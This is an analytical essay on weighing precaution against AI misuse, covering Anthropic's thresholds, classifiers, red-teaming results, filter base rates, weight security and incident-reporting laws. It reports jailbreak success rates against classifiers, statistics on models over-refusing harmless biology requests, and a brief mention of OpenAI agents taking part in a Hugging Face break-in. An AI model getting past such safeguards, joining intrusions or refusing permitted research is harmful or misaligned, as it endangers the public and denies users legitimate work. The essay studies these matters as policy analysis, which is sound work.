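If wrongly permitting a request is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, a regulator should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 1,000, even though nearly all the refusals will be unnecessary. This is the core of the case for precaution. But if the chance of harm is 1 in a million, the regulator has to refuse about a million harmless requests to prevent one disaster, and together those refusals are 1,000 times as bad as the disaster. The regulator therefore needs a rough estimate of the probability as well as of how much worse one error is than the other.

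The calculation also assumes that refusing prevents the harm. If nine out of ten attackers would switch to another model, while honest users would go without help, the chance of harm would have to be about ten times as high to justify refusing.

Governments have written this reasoning into the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a risky activity to show that it is safe. Sunstein objects that the stronger versions give no guidance, because precautions carry serious risks too.

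Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations illustrates his point. The government sped up the closures after Fukushima to avoid a rare disaster. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil-fuel power stations had replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, 11,000 people would die over ten years, but their deaths would be scattered among hospitals and hard to attribute to the policy.

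Drug regulation shows that safeguards against severe harm can also cause harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a drug many women took during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The US regulator had refused to approve it, and Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had done more harm than good. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. During the AIDS epidemic, dying patients protested that the regulator's caution was killing them, and the regulator created faster routes to approval. Regulators tend to notice when a drug kills patients but not when patients die waiting for one, because those deaths are much less visible.

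Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but argue that it needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm. The justification should be stronger still, they argue, if a measure burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They give the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the loss could have been enormous but impossible to measure.

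The best reply is to make the refusals narrow. Few people have a legitimate need for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily, so B is small for that request and L may be huge. A ban on all advanced biology would deny help to medical researchers, and a ban on a whole model would affect people who have nothing to do with biology. The difference between the two errors therefore strongly supports the narrow refusal but hardly supports the broader bans.

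### Prevention or resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and set out its position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they want a broad set of defences against its risks. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as when a hospital keeps treating patients while its computers are down.

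Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier doubted that restricting access to AI can prevent such harms. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium or another material that is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argue, and freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. A single technical breakthrough could then defeat the system, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on it.

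This objection is strongest where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and where people can repair the damage. After a cyberattack, for example, a company can restore its files and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. The objection is weaker for a lethal outbreak. Fast vaccines and cleaner indoor air could reduce deaths, but they can't undo the deaths that happen before they take effect.

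The disagreement is also partly about what counts as prevention. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures such as screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances. These measures are meant to stop an attack, so they are prevention by the usual definition, applied at a later step than the chatbot. Defenders can use protections at several steps, and their effects compound. Even a delay of a few months has some value if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could give them that time.

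Resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it requires many agencies, lawmakers and companies to cooperate, and that the US government is not known for such cooperation. Restricting a handful of AI developers is politically easier, which is partly why it tempts governments.

The claim of neglect is harder to assess now that funding is increasing. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* That is a large sum for a supposedly neglected cause, but it still has to be turned into practical improvements, such as repaired water systems. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If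 so, American society may be becoming less resilient even as interest in resilience grows.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

Other industries already apply different rules to different sizes of harm. An airline that loses a suitcase pays for it afterwards. For failures of the aircraft itself, US guidance has long set limits that tighten with severity:

| Worst likely effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
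|---|---|
| Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly with injuries ("major") | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people ("hazardous") | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft ("catastrophic") | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

Manufacturers must show this before the aircraft carries passengers. They must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

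This approach depends on rating the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing rated the unwanted activation of a flight-control system on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, and let the system rely on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. Someone classifying the failures of an AI agent has much less experience to go on than Boeing's engineers had.

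Nuclear power shows how a government can combine rules with compensation when no company could pay for the worst case. US operators need a licence before they start a reactor, and a 1957 law requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Fukushima. The law caps the companies' liability at roughly that amount, which weakens their incentive to be careful, so the licensing rules have to make up for the weaker incentive.

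Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval, which reveals the common side effects but not the rare ones. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore discover many rare and deadly side effects only after release. For example, the diabetes drug troglitazone came off the US market in 2000 after reports linked it to dozens of deaths from liver failure.

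Regulators can tolerate a drug with a rare, fatal side effect because the deaths come one at a time, so they can withdraw the drug after the first few dozen. A harm needs different safeguards when one event can do great damage before anyone can react, and rarity alone is a poor guide to that. By this test, a chatbot that worsens some users' delusions resembles a drug with a dangerous side effect, while AI help with a pandemic virus resembles a reactor accident. Chatbots are currently treated more leniently than drugs, which companies must test on people before selling.

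### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money from people whom AI is already hurting. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Unlike a future pandemic, a wrongful arrest based on faulty face recognition already has a victim who can testify. Critics also suspect that dramatic warnings benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful and directing lawmakers towards dangers that do not yet cost the companies money.

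People who worry about catastrophes answer that prevention has to come before there are victims, so their cause will look speculative until it is too late. They add that the people most at risk from a pandemic or a failing power grid are often the poor and ill people whom everyday AI harms also affect most.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the dispute in 3,555 research papers. About half came from AI ethics, which has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and half from AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from more capable systems. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field, and it rated 95.4% as not engaging substantively. Only 32 papers attacked the other side, and 59 tried to connect the two fields.

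The two groups' silence on each other's topics is probably mostly harmless specialisation, because a paper on biased lending does not need to discuss viruses. But it means they may solve the same problem twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups worry about secrecy, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak oversight.

The most direct evidence on public attention comes from experiments that political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. The results are weak evidence about competition for budgets or parliamentary time, which are much closer to fixed.

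A regulator with ten inspectors has to choose between visiting a virus laboratory and investigating a lending company. The conflict is smaller for safeguards that address both rare, severe harms and more common ones. A rule requiring developers to report incidents would cover both dangerous advice to a teenager and an AI agent breaking into a computer system, unless lawmakers limited it to events that could kill more than 50 people.

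## The safeguards in use and what they cost

Most safeguards against severe misuse of AI are voluntary measures that companies apply to their own models. Much of the public evidence about them is Anthropic's account of its own products, because Anthropic has published more figures about its safeguards than its rivals have.

### Acting before anyone proves the danger

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to add stronger protections to a model, whether or not anyone has misused it. Anthropic adopted the first policy with such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

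Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability, but could no longer rule it out.

In a trial that Anthropic describes in its February 2026 risk report, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists gave plans written with Opus 4 an average score of 63%, and plans written with only the internet 25%. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times as high, close to the threshold Anthropic had set of 2.8 times, or a score of about 70%. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true figure could have been above or below the threshold. Every plan also contained critical failures, and nobody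 knows how scores on such a test relate to the chance of a real attack.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold, and kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model was below it. Waiting for certainty would have meant releasing the model with weaker protections while running more trials.

### Thresholds after the 2026 revisions

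In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" where tests could not show whether they were safe or dangerous. Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and some of the protections it had planned for later models were more than any single company could put in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, lists four thresholds and what the company plans to do at each, regardless of its competitors:

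| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses and propose ways to detect such threats early |
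| Carry out sabotage, in a setting that relies heavily on it, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them |
| Do the work of all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Research much stronger security, log all critical AI development and get outside review of its risk reports |

Under its old policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers do not. It commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that capability level have contained the risk. It says it might also pause in other circumstances.

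Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The argument is plausible, but it makes the commitment weakest when several companies are competing closely and taking risks, which is when outsiders would most want it to hold.

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic, its models may significantly help these attackers but do not meet the new definition.

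In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects any leading developer to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants them to honour their thresholds even when they think a case should not count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

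Anthropic has since declared a threshold met when it could have waited. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November that it had reached its threshold for the pace of AI progress, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation covered a single model, while the statement to investors was about the company's overall rate of progress.

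### Filters for a narrow class of requests

The main protection Anthropic added to Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, programs that monitor requests and answers as the model works and block a narrow class of content, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to block the long, detailed guidance that a non-expert would need over weeks or months, not single facts that anyone can look up.

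Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first generation of these classifiers against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past a model's refusals. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation that uses much less compute and refuses fewer harmless requests.

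| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

For every $1 billion a company spends on running its models, the first generation would add $237 million and the second about $10 million. The second costs less because it screens in two stages. A very cheap check of the model's internal activity covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive classifier.

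Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people hired to attack the second generation of these classifiers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk weakness, but no method that worked across all the test questions. This is a good result, but 1,700 hours is about one person's working year, and a hostile state could spend far more time. In a public test in 2025, the first generation held out for five days, and then four people got through every level in the last two days.

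Anthropic therefore keeps testing. It pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new method that works across many questions, and more than 100 people a month take part. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated tester that met its goal of matching or exceeding their combined findings.

### A hundred dangerous requests in a billion

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a billion requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will catch 99 of the 100. It will also flag about a million harmless requests, so only about one flagged request in 10,000 is dangerous.

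A company that reported all of these people to the police would accuse roughly 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. Spending ten minutes on each flagged request would keep about 90 of its staff busy for a year.

A second filter makes the job manageable. Suppose it has the same error rates, sees only what the first one flagged, and makes its mistakes independently:

| | Innocent requests | Dangerous requests | Share that is dangerous |
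|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 999,999,900 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the first filter | About 1,000,000 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged by both filters | About 1,000 | 98 | 1 in 11 |

One person could review the remaining 1,100 or so requests in about five weeks. Human review is still necessary because ten of every eleven requests are innocent, and a student's question about a toxin can look much like an attacker's until someone reads the whole conversation.

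The result depends on the filters making different mistakes. If both are triggered by the same alarming words, the second might wrongly flag half of the innocent requests it receives, leaving 500,000 for people to review. Anthropic found that its check of the model's internal activity and its classifier each caught things the other missed.

Requiring both filters to agree reduces false alarms, but two of the 100 dangerous requests get through instead of one. A company whose priority is to catch dangerous requests can block whatever either filter flags. If the filters are independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both, but the company would refuse about two million innocent requests.

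Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it searched past conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check what people had written in 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a peaceful or a harmful purpose. The search does not show how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

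### Privacy and blocked research

In the example with two filters, software scans all one billion requests, and staff read about 1,000 private messages from innocent people. Some of those messages will concern an illness, unpublished research or a novel about a poisoner. To review them later, the company must also keep records, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Filters also interfere with legitimate biology. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests will refuse 500,000 out of a billion, mostly from people who work near the forbidden subject. A biologist may be refused every day, even though most other users never are.

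Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader safeguards than the narrow filters on Opus 4. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, it initially passed almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly for questions such as what a laboratory result means. That figure measures how much less the safeguard intrudes on users, not whether dangerous questions now reach the stronger model more often.

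Fable 5 also had safeguards, invisible to users, against some kinds of AI development. A researcher who cannot see that a safeguard has intervened may mistake its effect for a weakness of the model. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected. The company apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible.

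*BioFirewall* (2026) provides an outside measurement of the cost to biology. It records how often three Claude models refused to deal with biological sequences:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and far fewer harmless sequences, so a safeguard can often be made less intrusive with little loss of protection. But refusing even 7% of harmless sequences is a lot when toxins are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 belonged to a toxin, Opus 4.8 would refuse about 86 harmless sequences for each toxin it refused. Haiku 4.5, a weaker model to which Anthropic applies lighter protections, refused nothing.

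### Vetted users and staged release

Developers can reduce this drawback by exempting people with a good reason to ask. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its weapons classifiers and separately exempted a few hundred people. It also offers models without the classifiers to users with security clearances on secret US government networks.

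Since November 2025, exemptions at large organisations have gone only to individual employees who need them. This limits the damage if one account is compromised. Vetting works less well for independent scientists and small laboratories, which may have no institution to vouch for them. It also confirms identity more reliably than intent, and the ambiguous biological research that Anthropic found in 2026 came from working scientists.

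In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, then widens access as it learns more about the model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. It found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model in November. The delay had few downsides and gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But early users can reveal only the problems they encounter, and once a developer publishes the weights, it can't return to an earlier stage.

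### Protecting the weights

Filters, exemptions and account bans work because the model runs on the developer's computers. Someone who stole the weights would escape all of them, so Anthropic introduced stronger security together with its classifiers.

That security consists of more than 100 measures. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit helps because the files are so large. If a model took up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes could leave in a day, copying it would take 200 days, which would give the company a long time to notice.

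Anthropic believes this would make theft difficult for most attackers, but not for state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders. It cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading Claude model. This is weak evidence that the security works, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace and nobody knows how many thefts have been attempted.

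These measures slow down the company's own researchers, who need the weights every day. Other people hardly notice them, unlike a filter that refuses a biologist's question.

### Two layers with one switch

AI safeguards can fail together, as the three surgical checks did in the earlier example. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms its contractors used, which about 50,000 people could access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the recording of suspicious conversations, which should have revealed the first failure.

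A third protection, the vetting of contractors, was also weak. Outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic later judged that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. The platforms nominally had three layers of protection but in practice had very little for 11 months, and Anthropic published a risk report during that time without considering the platforms.

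Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that it was more likely than it had believed to have missed other problems of this kind. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low rather than very low.

Layers are more likely to fail separately if different people run them on different systems. A company can test whether they do, for example by sending a harmless message that should set off every alarm and checking that each one responds. Layers that another organisation runs are the most independent.

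### Referring users to the police

The police are one such layer, if a company tells them about a threat. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* reported that OpenAI had flagged conversations in which a man repeatedly threatened to kill his former girlfriend. A referral to the FBI led to his arrest.

The case shows that a referral can bring the police to someone who may be dangerous, which a refusal alone cannot do. Whether the referral prevented a murder is unclear, because many people who threaten to kill never try, and the police might have learned of the danger without OpenAI, since the man had also sent messages to the woman herself.

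The base-rate problem is worse here because a mistake can send armed officers to an innocent person's home. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and one in 100,000 writes something each week that reads like a threat to kill. That is 10,000 people a week, most of them angry, joking or writing fiction. A company has to choose a few of these cases, usually knowing only what the person typed.

Another drawback is hard for any company to measure. People with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot if they expect the police to visit as a result. That would be harmful if the chatbot might have persuaded them to seek help, but beneficial if it would have encouraged those thoughts.

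### Models that anyone can run

Developers cannot enforce most of these safeguards on open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot see what people ask, exempt some users from restrictions, close accounts or report threats. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or leave dangerous material out of the training data, but whoever downloads the model decides what other protections to run with it.

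*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter with downloadable weights. It labels each request safe or unsafe and names the most relevant rule. A hospital or small company that offers an open-weight model to the public could use such a filter without building one. This protects against misuse by the organisation's customers, but it does not constrain a person who runs a model privately without a filter.

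Attackers can download open-weight models, so safeguards on the best closed models deny them only the capabilities that the best open-weight models lack. The gap between the two was large in Anthropic's drone test. If open-weight models reach the same level a year later, the safeguards have given defenders an extra year to prepare.

Governments could restrict the release of the most dangerous open-weight models, but many legitimate users would lose the benefits of having the weights. A laboratory can run an open-weight model on its own machines to keep patients' data private, and outside researchers need a model's weights to study its internals.

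### Screening orders for DNA

A defence outside the model works whichever model an attacker uses. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from specialised companies. Before making anything, many of these companies compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Even someone with perfect instructions from an unfiltered model would then have to pass these checks, which the model's developer does not control.

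AI has made the comparison harder because software can now design proteins that differ from any on a list. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs whose makers had updated them for this problem. Two performed robustly and exceeded the standard in the US government's framework. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz considers the tools effective for now but says new approaches are urgently needed as AI design advances.

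A good screening program helps only where companies use it. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic welcomed a promise in the US government's AI Action Plan to strengthen screening. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in screening and in federal rules for risky research.

Screening DNA orders costs money and can delay a harmless order while someone investigates a match. But far fewer people order DNA than use chatbots, so false alarms are easier to handle. If one of a million orders a year were dangerous and a program wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, specialists would have about 1,000 orders to check, compared with about a million in the example with a billion requests.

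### The duty to report

Laws in California and New York require developers of frontier models to report what they call critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
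| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. OpenAI took until 20 July 2026 to find evidence that its agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July and a 15-day rule by 4 August. A short deadline therefore helps only if the developer monitors its models well. The break-in injured nobody, so it may not have been reportable unless it met the law's description of a model deceiving its developer.

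Reporting has fewer drawbacks than the other safeguards because it blocks no research and exposes few private conversations, but the penalties for failing to report are small. The largest developers covered have revenue of more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of one year's revenue. A company that expects a report to cause a scandal or a lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine. California's law, unlike New York's, protects employees who speak out, which makes an incident harder to hide.

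The laws can apply to a developer of open-weight models if it trained them with enough computing power, but the developer has no records of what people do with their copies. It would learn of most incidents from the news or the victims.

New York exempts the reports from public disclosure, and its new office will publish anonymised summaries only once a year, starting in 2028. If an agent causes an accident in early 2027, another company running a similar agent may not hear about it from the state for a year or more.
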